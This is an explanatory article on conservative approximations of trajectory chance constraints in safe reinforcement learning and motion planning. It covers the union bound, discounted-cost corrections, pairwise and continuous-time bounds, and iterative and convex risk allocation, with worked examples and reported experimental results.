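# Conservative approximations of trajectory chance constraints in reinforcement learning and planning

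## The requirement, and why it is replaced by a stricter one

A trajectory chance constraint limits the probability that a system leaves its safe region at any point of a run. An operator might accept, for instance, that a drone hits an obstacle on at most one flight in twenty, however long each flight lasts. Control engineers also call this a joint or mission-wide chance constraint. Such limits date back to the operations research of the 1950s. They began as a compromise, because requiring a constraint to hold under every possible disturbance can cost too much or be impossible, as Nemirovski and Shapiro point out in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (2006).

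Planning and reinforcement learning both use trajectory chance constraints. In planning, a computer works out how to act from a known model of the system. In reinforcement learning, it improves how it acts by trial and error, usually in simulation. People in both fields usually replace the constraint with a stricter one that is easier to compute with, at some loss of performance.

### A limit on the whole run

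The usual setting is a finite-horizon Markov decision process. A run starts in a state s_0 and lasts T time steps. At each step the controller picks an action, and the next state is drawn from a distribution that depends only on the current state and that action. Each step also has a cost, such as fuel or time. A policy π is a rule, possibly randomized, for picking actions based on what has happened so far. The starting state and the policy together determine the probability of every event in a run.

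Now divide the states into a safe set and the rest, and suppose that s_0 is safe. A run fails if at least one of the states s_1, …, s_T lies outside the safe set. The failure probability p(π) is the probability of that event, and the constraint reads

p(π) = P(s_t is unsafe for some t from 1 to T) ≤ δ,

where δ is the risk allowance. The task is to find, among the policies that satisfy this, the one with the lowest expected total cost J(π).

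A limit on each step separately, P(s_t is unsafe) ≤ δ for every t, is much weaker than this requirement. With ten steps and δ = 0.05, a policy can satisfy every per-step limit and still fail on half of its runs, if each failed run is unsafe at only one step and the failures are spread evenly over the ten steps. If each step instead failed independently with probability 0.05, about 40% of runs would fail. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) note in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that per-step limits are popular for tasks with no end, because the probability of staying safe forever in such tasks is zero under mild assumptions. For a task that does end, they argue that a guarantee on the entire trajectory is generally more meaningful.

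Reinforcement learning mostly uses a different constraint, a limit on expected accumulated cost. The designer assigns a safety cost to each step (say, 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere) and requires the expected sum over a run to stay below a threshold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists more than twenty works under this formulation and four under the trajectory chance constraint. Very different policies can have the same expected sum. If runs last ten steps, a policy that is unsafe for one step on half of its runs averages 0.5 unsafe steps per run, and so does a policy that is unsafe for all ten steps on one run in twenty. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives planetary rovers as a case where safety on average is the wrong requirement, since a single violation may end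 the mission.

Whether the cumulative constraint is stricter than the probabilistic one depends on its threshold, and the literature seems to disagree on which is stricter. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the cumulative constraint as a more lenient form of the probabilistic one. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that a suitable choice of cost makes the cumulative constraint imply the probabilistic one, though the two are not equivalent. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the threshold is δ, the cumulative constraint is stricter, because every failed run contains at least one unsafe step (this is the union bound in another form). If the threshold is instead an average of half an unsafe step per run, the cumulative constraint permits far more failure than a 5% allowance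 does.

Many algorithms also discount costs, multiplying a cost at step t by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, an unsafe tenth and final step counts for 0.35, so a threshold of 0.05 admits a policy that fails at that step on 14% of its runs. A reader needs to know both the threshold and the discount factor to infer anything about failure probability from a claim that "the safety constraint was satisfied".

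### Why the true limit is hard to impose

The standard way to compute a policy from a model is dynamic programming. It works backwards from the last step and finds, for each state, the lowest cost still to come. For this to work the total has to be a sum of terms, each depending on one step. Failure is not such a sum. Write 1[·] for the function that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

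1[run fails] = 1 − 1[s_1 safe] × 1[s_2 safe] × … × 1[s_T safe],

and the product ties all the steps together. After one unsafe step, a second one changes nothing.

The damage done by an unsafe state at step 7 therefore depends on whether the run had already failed by step 6, which generally can't be determined from the state at step 7. A policy that depends only on the current state may thus be worse than one with memory. Schmid and colleagues identify this as the only difficulty of trajectory constraints that per-step constraints don't share. When the model is known, adding one bit to the state, the safety flag, is enough to resolve it.

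The set of permitted policies is also generally not convex, so a setting halfway between two permitted settings may not be permitted. Suppose a vehicle has one adjustable setting x between 0 and 1. With probability 4% a gust comes from the left, and the run stays safe only if x ≤ 0. With probability 4% a gust comes from the right, and the run stays safe only if x ≥ 1. In the remaining 92% of runs any setting is safe. The settings x = 0 and x = 1 each fail on 4% of runs, while x = 0.5 fails on 8%. An allowance of 5% therefore permits both extremes but not the midpoint, even though each gust imposes only a linear inequality on x. An optimiser that makes small improvements from x = 0 will never reach x = 1, even if x = 1 performs better. Choosing between x = 0 and x = 1 by a coin toss before the run, and keeping that setting until the end, fails on 4% of runs. Randomising over whole policies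 in this way restores convexity, unlike averaging their parameters.

The probability p is also hard to compute. Nemirovski and Shapiro cite a result of Khachiyan's for a single linear inequality with independent, uniformly distributed coefficients, which is about the simplest case. Even there, unless P = NP (which few computer scientists believe), no algorithm can compute the probability to high accuracy in time polynomial in the number of coefficients. The general alternative is simulation, which needs more runs as the allowed failure probability shrinks. Estimating a failure probability near 5% with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 1,900 runs. Near 0.1% it takes about 100,000, and an optimiser has to repeat the estimate for each policy it considers.

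Reinforcement learning had a further obstacle because many of its algorithms follow a gradient, an estimate of how the objective changes with the policy's parameters. *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies its main challenge as the lack of readily available explicit gradients for probabilistic constraints, and notes that earlier work had replaced the probability with a bound. This is now a smaller obstacle. Mestres and colleagues derive the gradient from the likelihood-ratio identity, a general method that needs only the outcome of each run and the log-probabilities of its actions. The gradient estimate is still noisy, because each run yields only a yes or no, and when failures are rare almost every run yields the same answer.

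Some problems can therefore be solved with the original constraint, and the argument for replacing it with a stricter one is weaker than it was ten years ago. The argument is still strong for large models and for very small allowed probabilities of violation. For tasks without a fixed end, *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes computing a policy without conservative approximations as an open challenge.

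### The idea behind the substitutes

A conservative approximation is a substitute constraint such that every policy that meets it also meets the original. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues define it by requiring that the policies that satisfy the substitute form a subset of those that satisfy the true constraint. The best policy under the substitute therefore meets the true constraint, though it is probably not the best policy that does. The definition doesn't limit how much smaller the subset can be, so even a constraint that no policy can meet would qualify.

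Nearly all the substitutes in use come from one observation. Give each state a number g(s), the constraint function, which is positive when the state is unsafe and zero or negative when it is safe. The distance by which a vehicle has crossed a boundary would do. The worst margin, Z, is the largest value of g along the run, so the run fails exactly when Z > 0. Now 1[Z > 0] is a step function of Z, and its average over runs is the failure probability:

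p = E[1[Z > 0]].

Let Y be any quantity computed from the run that is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the run fails. Y is at least as large as the step function on every run, so E[Y] ≥ p, and imposing E[Y] ≤ δ guarantees p ≤ δ. The main difficulty is choosing Y. Setting Y to the number of unsafe steps, K, gives the sum over time steps that comes from the union bound. Using a piecewise-linear function of Z instead leads to conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes.

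For functions of the margin, Nemirovski and Shapiro give the conditions in general form. Take a function ψ that is non-negative, convex and never decreasing, with ψ(0) = 1 and larger values above zero. Then

p ≤ E[ψ(Z/t)] for every t > 0.

The scale t is free, so one can choose the value that gives the tightest limit. The convexity of ψ helps with computation. If the margin is convex in the decision variables for each possible disturbance, then the average of ψ is also convex in them, and a solver can find the global optimum.

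A convex approximation can exclude acceptable settings, whichever ψ is used. In the example of the vehicle with two gusts, x = 0 and x = 1 both satisfy the true limit, but x = 0.5 violates it. Any convex set that contains both x = 0 and x = 1 also contains x = 0.5, so a convex conservative approximation must exclude at least one of the two acceptable settings.

How much a given Y wastes on a given policy can be written exactly:

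E[Y] − p = E[Y × 1[run is safe]] + E[(Y − 1) × 1[run fails]].

The first term comes from safe runs on which Y is still positive, such as near misses. The second comes from the amount by which Y exceeds 1 on failed runs. For the step count K, the first term is zero because a safe run has no unsafe steps, but the second can be large.

### Putting a price on violation

Choosing a substitute leaves open how to enforce it. A common method moves the constraint into the objective at a price. Let G(π) be the quantity under the limit, either p(π) itself or a substitute E[Y]. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

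L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ(G(π) − δ).

If a policy meets the limit, the second term is zero or negative, so L(π, λ) ≤ J(π). Minimising L over all policies with λ fixed therefore gives a lower bound on the optimal cost of the constrained problem. The best multiplier gives the highest such bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the optimal cost.

The multiplier and the substitute are separate choices, but they affect each other. If G is an expected sum over steps, λ joins the running cost, so each unsafe step adds λ and the problem becomes an ordinary unconstrained one. This is much of the reason expected-cost limits are popular. If G is the failure probability itself, the penalty λ must apply once per failed run, however many of its steps are unsafe, and a penalty that depends only on the current state cannot do this.

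### Two measures of conservatism, and two policies

Two quantities measure how conservative a result is. The unused allowance is δ − p(π), the gap between the failure probability the designer permitted and the chosen policy's actual failure probability. The extra cost is J(π) minus the lowest cost of any policy that meets the true constraint. Simulation can estimate the unused allowance. The extra cost is harder to estimate because it depends on the solution to the original problem, which the substitute was meant to avoid solving, so in practice one computes a bound on it instead.

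Nemirovski and Shapiro report both measures for an investment problem with a single decision rather than many steps. They spread one dollar over cash and 64 risky assets to maximise a level of profit that the portfolio would miss with probability at most 5%. Their substitute, built on an exponential ψ, gave a profit level of 0.0586, which the portfolio missed in 0.2% of 10,000 simulations, so about 96% of the allowance went unused. The true optimum was at most 0.0799 (with 99.9% confidence), so the loss in profit was at most about 27%. The unused allowance can be large even when the loss is zero, as happens when the best policy without the constraint is already very safe.

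Using the full failure allowance is also not always desirable. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, construct a one-step problem in which an action with zero cost always fails and an action with cost 1 succeeds half the time. If the required safety is 25%, the optimal policy chooses each action with probability one half. It uses the full allowance by choosing certain failure in half of its runs. Where failure means a crash, few operators would want that, and some slack may be welcome.

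Two invented policies will make the later comparisons concrete. The task has T = 10 steps and the allowance is δ = 0.05.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail | 4% | 2% |
| Unsafe steps in each failed run | 1 | 5 |
| Unused allowance | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Both policies meet the trajectory chance constraint, and B is safer by this measure, with half as many failed runs. B's failures last five times as long, but the constraint does not depend on their duration. This is appropriate if the first unsafe step is the crash. If the harm grows with the time spent in unsafe states, as in an overheated room, the designer should limit something other than the failure probability.

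## Adding up the risk of each time step

The simplest choice of Y is K, the number of unsafe steps in a run. This choice replaces the limit on the failure probability with a limit on the expected value of K, which standard planning and learning algorithms can handle.

### The union bound

Write the count as a sum over the run:

K = 1[s_1 unsafe] + … + 1[s_T unsafe].

K is never negative and is at least 1 on every failed run, as the general argument requires of Y, so

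p = P(K ≥ 1) ≤ E[K] = P(s_1 unsafe) + … + P(s_T unsafe).

This is the union bound, and also Markov's inequality, P(K ≥ a) ≤ E[K]/a for any non-negative K, with a = 1. The equality on the right holds however strongly the steps depend on each other, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

The substitute, E[K] ≤ δ, is thus an ordinary expected-cost limit without discounting. A planner needs only the distribution of the state at each step, not the joint distribution of the whole run. Wachi and colleagues trace its use for trajectory chance constraints to Ono and colleagues (2015).

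The calculation is especially simple with Gaussian noise. Celik, Abdulsamad and Peters (2019), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Non-linear Systems with Unknown Stochastic Dynamics*, apply the bound in model-based reinforcement learning, where the algorithm fits a model to sampled runs and plans with it. They give each step the same allowance, δ/T. If the safe region has a flat boundary, the limit for one step becomes a minimum distance between the average position and that boundary, measured in standard deviations. For δ = 0.05, the minimum distance is 1.64 standard deviations for a single step, 2.58 for each of ten steps, and 3.29 for each of a hundred.

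The distance grows slowly because the tails of a Gaussian are thin, so a sum that overstates the risk tenfold may require less than one standard deviation of extra clearance. Heavier tails would require more. Celik and colleagues call this step a relaxation, as some other papers do, although it makes the constraint stricter. Their guarantee applies to the fitted model, and the bound does not account for errors in the fit.

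### How much the sum overstates the risk

Because K is zero on safe runs,

E[K] = p × (average number of unsafe steps in a failed run).

The sum of the per-step risks equals the probability that a run fails if every failed run has exactly one unsafe step. In the worst case, every failed run is unsafe at all T steps, and the sum is T times that probability.

Suppose each of ten steps is unsafe with probability 0.5%, so E[K] = 0.05. If the steps are independent, the failure probability is 1 − 0.995^10, or 4.89%, and the bound of 5% is only slightly too high. If instead the same 0.5% of runs are unsafe at all ten steps, the failure probability is 0.5% and the bound is ten times too large. The per-step probabilities are identical in the two cases, so any calculation that uses only those probabilities gives the same result for both.

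If violations at different steps are independent and the per-step risks sum to δ, the sum exceeds the probability of at least one violation by at most δ²/2. The sum is a loose bound when unsafe steps cluster, as they usually do in physical systems. For example, a vehicle that has drifted into a forbidden zone is likely to still be there a moment later.

Some planners instead assume that the steps are independent and estimate the risk as 1 minus the product of the per-step safety probabilities. Patil and Tanaka (2021) warn in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* that this can underestimate the risk. If at most one of the ten steps above were unsafe on any run, the true risk would be 5% and the estimate 4.89%. The error is small here, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, and it is only about a tenth of a percentage point lower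 than the sum.

The two invented policies show what the test does in practice, again with T = 10 and δ = 0.05.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability, p | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Unsafe steps per failed run | 1 | 5 |
| Expected unsafe steps, E[K] | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Verdict of the sum | accepted | rejected |

The test accepts the policy that fails twice as often. To pass, B would have to cut its failures to 1% of runs or leave the unsafe region sooner. An optimiser under this constraint will therefore use fuel or time to shorten failures, which does not help satisfy the trajectory chance constraint.

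Ending each run at its first unsafe state removes the overcount, because K can then never exceed 1. Many simulators already do this when a robot falls or crashes. But a run that stops early also stops accumulating costs, so failure can lower the total cost that the optimiser minimises, unless the designer adds the costs that would have followed.

### What happens on a finer time grid

Real vehicles move continuously, but a planner checks them only at chosen moments. Adding more moments makes the sum of the per-step risks overestimate the trajectory's risk by more, even though checking more often should give a better estimate.

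Suppose policy B's steps last one second each, so a failed run is unsafe for about five seconds. Checking every tenth of a second finds about 50 unsafe moments in such a run, and E[K] rises from 0.10 to about 1. The failure probability hardly changes, since the finer grid adds only the runs with brief excursions that the coarse one missed. In general, E[K] is roughly the expected time spent in the unsafe region divided by the grid spacing. As the spacing shrinks, E[K] grows without limit, while the true risk converges to its continuous-time value. On a fine enough grid, a planner that enforces E[K] ≤ δ will therefore reject every policy with appreciable risk.

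A coarse grid has the opposite fault. The vehicle can cross a corner of an obstacle between two checks, so the sum may fall below the true risk instead of bounding it. Patil and Tanaka (2022), in *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, measured both faults on 100 simulated trajectories of a ground robot among random obstacles. The trajectories were deliberately risky, with an average collision probability of 0.27, estimated from 100,000 simulated runs of each. Each average below is that figure plus the reported bias.

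| Sampling rate | Average sum of per-step risks | Trajectories on which the sum was not too low |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 59% |
| 20 | 0.58 | 82% |
| 55 | 1.77 | 100% |
| 100 | 3.25 | 100% |

At a rate of 10, overestimates and underestimates cancel, so the average looks perfect even though the sum is too low for about four trajectories in ten. Between rates 55 and 100, the sum grows almost exactly in proportion to the rate, but it is already far above 1 and therefore useless to the planner.

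More recent planners can also violate the chance constraint between checks. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026) compares continuous-time planners with discrete-time versions by sampling their trajectories between the planned steps. The discrete-time versions satisfied the constraint less often as the environments grew more complex, and never in the most constrained environment. A claim that a moving system meets a 5% risk limit therefore means little unless it includes the time between checks.

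### Covering the time between checks

For one kind of noise there is an exact way to cover a whole interval with a single check. Brownian motion is the continuous random walk that engineers often use to model accumulated disturbances. Let w(t) be such a motion in one dimension, starting at 0, with a wall at distance d. The reflection principle gives

P(w reaches d at some time up to t) = 2 × P(w(t) ≥ d).

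After a path first touches the wall at d, it is equally likely to end above or below d, so half of the paths that touch the wall finish beyond it. Every path that finishes beyond the wall must have touched it, so the chance of touching the wall is twice the chance of finishing beyond it. If the wall is two standard deviations away at time t, the chance of being beyond it at that moment is 2.3% and the chance of having touched it by then is 4.6%.

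In 2017, Ariu and colleagues used this principle to build a bound that Patil and Tanaka describe and then improve. The method divides the planned path into segments and places a flat wall between each segment and the obstacle. The robot's deviation towards that wall is then a one-dimensional Brownian motion. The method doubles the probability that the robot is beyond the wall at the end of each segment, then adds up the results to get an upper bound on the continuous-time risk. It needs calculations only at the ends of segments, but it overcounts the risk because each term covers all the time since the start of the run, not just its own segment.

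Patil and Tanaka remove that excess by conditioning on where the robot is when the segment begins. If it is already beyond the wall, the segment has failed. If not, the motion from that point is a fresh Brownian motion, and the reflection principle applies to it. Each segment's risk is then

P(beyond the wall at the start) + 2 × P(inside at the start and beyond at the end),

which is exact for a flat wall. On the same 100 trajectories this lowered the average bound from 1.24 with the method of Ariu and colleagues to 0.93. Both bounds were high enough every time, but with a true average of 0.27 they were still very loose. The remaining overcount comes from adding the segments, since a robot beyond the wall at the end of one segment is also beyond it, or close to it, at the start of the next.

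### Counting visits instead of steps

Subtracting the overlap between neighbouring steps removes much of this overcount. Suppose a failed run has m unsafe steps. At most m − 1 pairs of neighbouring steps can both be unsafe, so m minus the number of such pairs is at least 1. Averaging over runs gives

p ≤ Σ P(s_t unsafe) − Σ P(s_{t−1} and s_t both unsafe).

The right-hand side is the expected number of separate visits to the unsafe region. Since runs start in a safe state, it also equals

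Σ P(s_{t−1} safe and s_t unsafe),

so the bound is again an expected-cost limit, this time with a cost of 1 for each entry into the unsafe region and no charge for staying there. Any algorithm that accepts costs on transitions between states can use it, and it is never looser than the limit on E[K].

If policy B's five unsafe steps are consecutive, each failed run contains one visit. The bound then falls to 0.02, which is exactly the failure probability, and B passes. If the unsafe steps are the first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth, no two are consecutive, so the bound stays at 0.10.

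A cost on entry can also change which policy is optimal. Once the agent is inside the unsafe region, leaving does not reduce the cost, and the policy may keep the agent there if leaving would risk a second entry. This is a problem only if the designer also wanted to limit the time spent in the unsafe region.

In Hunter's inequality, from probability theory, the subtracted pairs can be the links of any tree that connects all the steps, so they need not be neighbours. This works because any m steps have at most m − 1 tree links among them. The best tree gives the tightest bound of this type. In a 2021 paper, Patil and Tanaka compared several such bounds on 100 trajectories of a robot that corrected its course as it went, using 100,000 simulated runs of each trajectory as the reference.

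| Bound | Mean absolute error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound | 40.6% | 0.01 s |
| Hunter, best tree | 8.6% | 2.41 s |
| Hunter, neighbouring steps only | 10.3% | 0.18 s |
| Simulation (reference) | – | 46.83 s |

Using only neighbouring pairs gives most of the gain and takes less than a tenth of the computation needed to find the best tree. This is expected if most failures are single uninterrupted visits.

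Pair probabilities also give lower bounds on the risk, and these show how much an upper bound could be wasting. Let S_1 be the sum of the per-step probabilities and S_2 the sum over all pairs of steps. Dawson and Sankoff's inequality is

p ≥ 2S_1/(k + 1) − 2S_2/(k(k + 1)),

where k is 1 plus the whole-number part of 2S_2/S_1. Policy B has S_1 = 0.10 and, with ten pairs of unsafe steps in each failed run, S_2 = 0.20. So k = 5 and the lower bound is 0.02, again the exact answer. An engineer who knew only that the union bound gave 0.10 could conclude from this that the true risk might be as low as 2%. On Patil and Tanaka's trajectories the inequality was less precise, with a mean error of 16.7%.

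Subtracting neighbouring pairs slows the growth on a fine time grid but does not stop it. A path with Brownian noise crosses a boundary many times in quick succession, so the number of separate visits detected grows roughly as the square root of the sampling rate. A bound that holds in continuous time avoids this by treating each segment as a whole. When Patil and Tanaka combined their exact segment risks with a correction for neighbouring segments, the average bound on the 2022 trajectories fell from 0.93 to 0.55 and still did not underestimate the risk on any of the 100. The discrete sum at a rate of 20 had a similar average, 0.58, but underestimated the risk on 18% of the trajectories.

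Even the best of these continuous-time bounds averaged twice the true risk, for trajectories much riskier than most operators would accept. It also assumes a restrictive model with linear motion, Brownian noise and a robot that follows its plan without correcting for drift.

### Using independent directions of noise

Another way to account for dependence between steps works when the noise is Gaussian and enters the constraints additively. Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard (2019), in *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises*, treat all the constrained quantities of a run as one random vector and rotate the coordinates so that its components are independent. The method then looks for a box, with one interval for each component, that lies wholly inside the safe region. Because the components are independent, the probability that the vector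 falls in the box is exactly the product of the interval probabilities. The optimiser adjusts the intervals along with the controls so that this product is at least 1 − δ. This method's conservatism comes from the parts of the safe region that the box leaves out.

The first example from Li and colleagues has two masses joined by a spring and a damper, with a control force on one mass and a random force on the other. Both positions must stay on the safe side of a boundary for 20 half-second steps. Li and colleagues compared the box with a union bound over all 40 constraints and checked each solution on 10,000 simulated runs.

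| Allowance, δ | Failures, union bound | Failures, box | Cost, union bound | Cost, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.2% | 22.6% | 729.7 | 597.7 |
| 20% | 2.2% | 8.9% | 788.4 | 695.9 |

The union bound left about nine-tenths of the allowance unused in both cases. The solver could divide δ unequally among the constraints, so a poor division does not explain this. The box used roughly half of the allowance and cut the cost by 18% and 12%. However, these allowances are very large, and few safety cases would permit 20% failure. The second example, which controls the pitch of an F-16 aircraft over ten steps of 0.1 seconds, covers a more useful range of required safety probabilities, from 50% to 99%. The box again gave lower costs and failure rates closer to the allowance.

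The box took longer to solve than the union bound on the aircraft problem, averaging 4.9 seconds compared with 1.8. Its optimization problem is also generally not convex, so the solver may stop at a solution that is only locally best. The union-bound version is convex when the cost is convex, the average state depends linearly on the controls (up to a constant) and the required probability exceeds one half.

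The union bound can also be tighter than the box. Suppose one constraint accounts for nearly all the risk and limits the sum of two independent disturbances. The union bound is then almost exact because the other constraints add very little risk. A box must limit each disturbance separately, so it excludes many safe combinations.

### The correction for discounted costs

If the algorithm discounts costs, the guarantee needs a correction, which Mestres and colleagues derive. They count the starting state as well, so a run has T + 1 states, and each state receives an allowance of δ/(T + 1). With U_t equal to 1 if s_t is unsafe and 0 otherwise, the constraint is

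E[Σ γ^t U_t] ≤ (δ/(T + 1)) × Σ γ^t, with t running from 0 to T.

With γ = 1 this is E[K] ≤ δ. With γ below 1, an unsafe final state has a weight of only γ^T, so the undiscounted count can be as much as γ^(−T) times the discounted one. The constraint then guarantees only

p ≤ δ × κ(γ), where κ(γ) = (1 − γ^(T+1)) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ)γ^T).

The factor κ is never less than 1, and it approaches 1 as γ does.

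With T = 10, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, κ is 1.79 and the guarantee weakens from 5% to 8.9%. A policy that is safe until the last state and unsafe there on 8.9% of its runs satisfies the discounted constraint with equality.

To restore the 5% guarantee, Mestres and colleagues divide the per-state allowance by κ, which lowers it here from 0.45% to 0.25%. The corrected constraint simplifies to E[Σ γ^t U_t] ≤ δγ^T. It is as strict as necessary for failures in the last state, but much stricter than necessary for early ones. For example, it allows a policy that is only ever unsafe at t = 1 to fail on at most 1.9% of its runs, instead of 5%.

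In their robot experiments, Mestres and colleagues found that discounting and smoothing the safety cost worked better than leaving it undiscounted. The smoothed cost gives safe states less credit the closer they are to the boundary. It is never lower than the original cost, so it keeps the guarantee but adds some conservatism.

The correction is impractical for long runs. With T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, κ is about 23,000, so the uncorrected constraint gives no guarantee that a policy stays within a 5% allowance. The corrected constraint limits the discounted count to about two in a million, and a policy that ever fails early in a run is very unlikely to meet that limit.

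## Sharing the permitted risk among time steps

A limit on the sum of the per-step risks does not fix how much risk each step may carry. A learning algorithm that constrains E[K] can leave this open, since any combination of risks with a small enough sum will do. Planners usually settle it, because a separate limit for each step turns a problem about probabilities into one about distances, which ordinary path-planning software can solve. The planner gives step t a share δ_t of the allowance and requires

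P(s_t unsafe) ≤ δ_t for every t, with δ_1 + … + δ_T ≤ δ.

The union bound then guarantees p ≤ δ, whatever the individual shares are. Equal shares of δ/T are the simplest choice but rarely the best. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems with Constraints on Probability of Failure*, give the example of a racing driver who passes close to the wall at a corner, where this saves time, but stays well away from it on the straight, where going closer would save nothing. They use the term risk allocation for dividing the allowance among time steps.

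### From a share to a safety distance

Suppose the vehicle's position error at step t is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ_t in the direction of a flat wall. To keep the risk at that step within δ_t, the planned position must stay at least

d_t = σ_t × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ_t)

from the wall. Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the q-quantile of the standard Gaussian distribution, the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability q. At exactly this distance, the vehicle is beyond the wall with probability δ_t.

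In their MIT teaching notes *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ayton and Levine (2016) point out that with linear dynamics and a fixed sequence of commands, σ_t depends on the noise but not on the commands. The planner can therefore compute every distance before it starts planning. If the cost is also linear, the remaining problem is a linear program.

A vehicle avoids a box-shaped obstacle if it is on the outer side of at least one face, so the planner only needs to find one face that the vehicle clears with probability at least 1 − δ_t. Choosing the face makes the problem a mixed-integer program, which is slower to solve. Relying on a single face also wastes some of the permitted risk when the vehicle is clear of several faces at once.

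Now take a run with two steps, the same σ at both, and δ = 0.05. The distances are in standard deviations.

| Shares | Distance at step 1 | Distance at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 and 0.025 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 0.045 and 0.005 | 1.70 | 2.58 |

The unequal split lets the vehicle pass 0.26 standard deviations closer at step 1 but requires it to stay 0.62 standard deviations further away at step 2. If the vehicle is in open space at step 2, the extra distance there does not make the plan worse, so the unequal split is better. If extra distance makes the plan worse at both steps, the unequal split beats the equal one only when a unit of distance matters at least 2.3 times as much at step 1 as at step 2.

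At the best split, moving a little risk from one step to the other no longer helps. Raising δ_t shortens the distance at a rate of σ_t/φ(z_t), where z_t is the distance in standard deviations and φ is the Gaussian density. At the optimum, both steps have the same value of this rate multiplied by how much a unit of distance worsens the objective. The split of 0.045 and 0.005 is optimal when a unit of distance worsens the objective about 6.6 times as much at step 1 as at step 2.

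No time step's share can exceed δ, so with δ = 0.05 every distance must be at least 1.64 standard deviations. Compared with equal shares, an uneven division can therefore shorten a distance by at most 0.32 standard deviations on a run of two steps, 0.93 on ten steps and 1.65 on a hundred. The division matters most on long runs where the constraint is tight at only a few steps.

### Iterative risk allocation

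Ono and Williams find the shares by trial and correction:

1. Give every step the share δ/T.
2. Compute the safety distances and find the cheapest plan that keeps them.
3. For each step, compute r_t, the actual probability of being unsafe under this plan. If r_t equals δ_t, the constraint is binding. If r_t is smaller, the constraint is slack.
4. Cut the share of each slack step to αδ_t + (1 − α)r_t, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
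5. Divide the freed allowance equally among the binding steps.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the cost no longer improves.

The cost can't rise from one round to the next, because the old plan still meets every limit. After the cuts, each slack step keeps at least as large a share of the risk as it uses, and the binding limits then become looser.

In the two-step example, suppose step 2 is in open space and its actual risk is always 0.001. With α = 0.3, the first round cuts the share of step 2 from 0.025 to 0.0082 and raises that of step 1 to 0.0418, so the distance at step 1 falls from 1.96 to 1.73. The distance falls to 1.68 after the second round and approaches 1.65 with further rounds. Taking back all the unused share at once (α = 0) would be quicker here, but in general it would leave the slack steps no margin for changes in the plan.

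The algorithm reallocates only unused allowance, so it can leave allowance at one step that would be more useful at another. Suppose the objective penalizes distance from the wall at both steps, 6.6 times as heavily at the first as at the second. The plan with the lowest penalty then goes as close to the wall as allowed at both steps, so both constraints bind in the first round and the algorithm stops with equal shares. The best split would reduce the total penalty by about 8%. Ono and Williams acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to reach the global optimum.

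They tested it on an underwater vehicle that maps the floor of Monterey Bay. The planner had to keep the vehicle as low as possible for 20 steps of five seconds, with at most a 5% chance of hitting the seabed. They estimated the failure probabilities from 100,000 simulated runs.

| Method | Average planned height above seabed | Runs that failed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 99.3 | under 0.001% | 1.9 s |
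| Iterative risk allocation | 55.2 | 3.7% | 4.1 s |
| Particle control | 51.1 | 8.5% | 481.2 s |

The ellipsoid method, from a 2004 thesis by van Hessem, was the usual approach before risk allocation. It puts an ellipsoid around the plan that contains the actual outcome with probability 1 − δ, and requires the whole ellipsoid to lie in the safe region. The method therefore treats every outcome outside the ellipsoid as a failure, even if the vehicle has strayed away from the wall. It becomes more conservative as the number of random quantities grows. With 20 of them and δ = 0.05, the ellipsoid extends 5.60 standard deviations in every direction, whereas splitting the risk equally over 20 flat constraints requires a margin of only 2.81 standard deviations.

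Particle control optimises the plan directly against a sample of disturbances. Ono and Williams used 20 samples, so the planner could accept failure on one of them, and the resulting plan exceeded the 5% limit. They argue that the best valid plan has a cost between 51.1 and 55.2, which would put their own within 10% of the optimum. This is plausible, but a plan from 20 samples isn't necessarily the lowest-cost plan with its failure rate, so 51.1 is not a strict lower bound.

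The large gain over the ellipsoid also mixes two changes, a tighter bound and a better division. The comparison doesn't separate them.

### Choosing the shares and the plan together

Convex risk allocation optimises the shares and the plan together. This works because, for a fixed σ_t, the distance σ_t × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ_t) is a convex function of δ_t when δ_t is at most one half. If the dynamics are linear and the cost and safe region are convex, choosing the plan and the shares is a single convex problem, so a solver can find the global optimum. In the two-step example, it would find the split of 0.045 and 0.005 directly, even when both constraints bind from the start.

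Dawson, Jasour and colleagues (2023), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for High-DOF Robots in Uncertain Environments*, credit this method to Blackmore and Ono (2009). They describe a trade-off between iterative allocation, which solves a series of linear programs, and convex allocation, which solves a single harder problem. For a linear system with Gaussian noise and a convex safe region, there seems to be little reason to prefer the iterative version unless the available solver accepts only fixed distances. The main advantage of the iterative version is that it can be wrapped around almost any planner.

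### When feedback changes the spread

So far σ_t has been fixed. But a vehicle can reduce σ_t by measuring its position and correcting its course, and a planner can choose the strength of these corrections along with the path. The safety distance is then the product of two unknowns, the spread σ_t and the quantile. This product is generally not convex, so the argument for solving for all the unknowns at once no longer applies.

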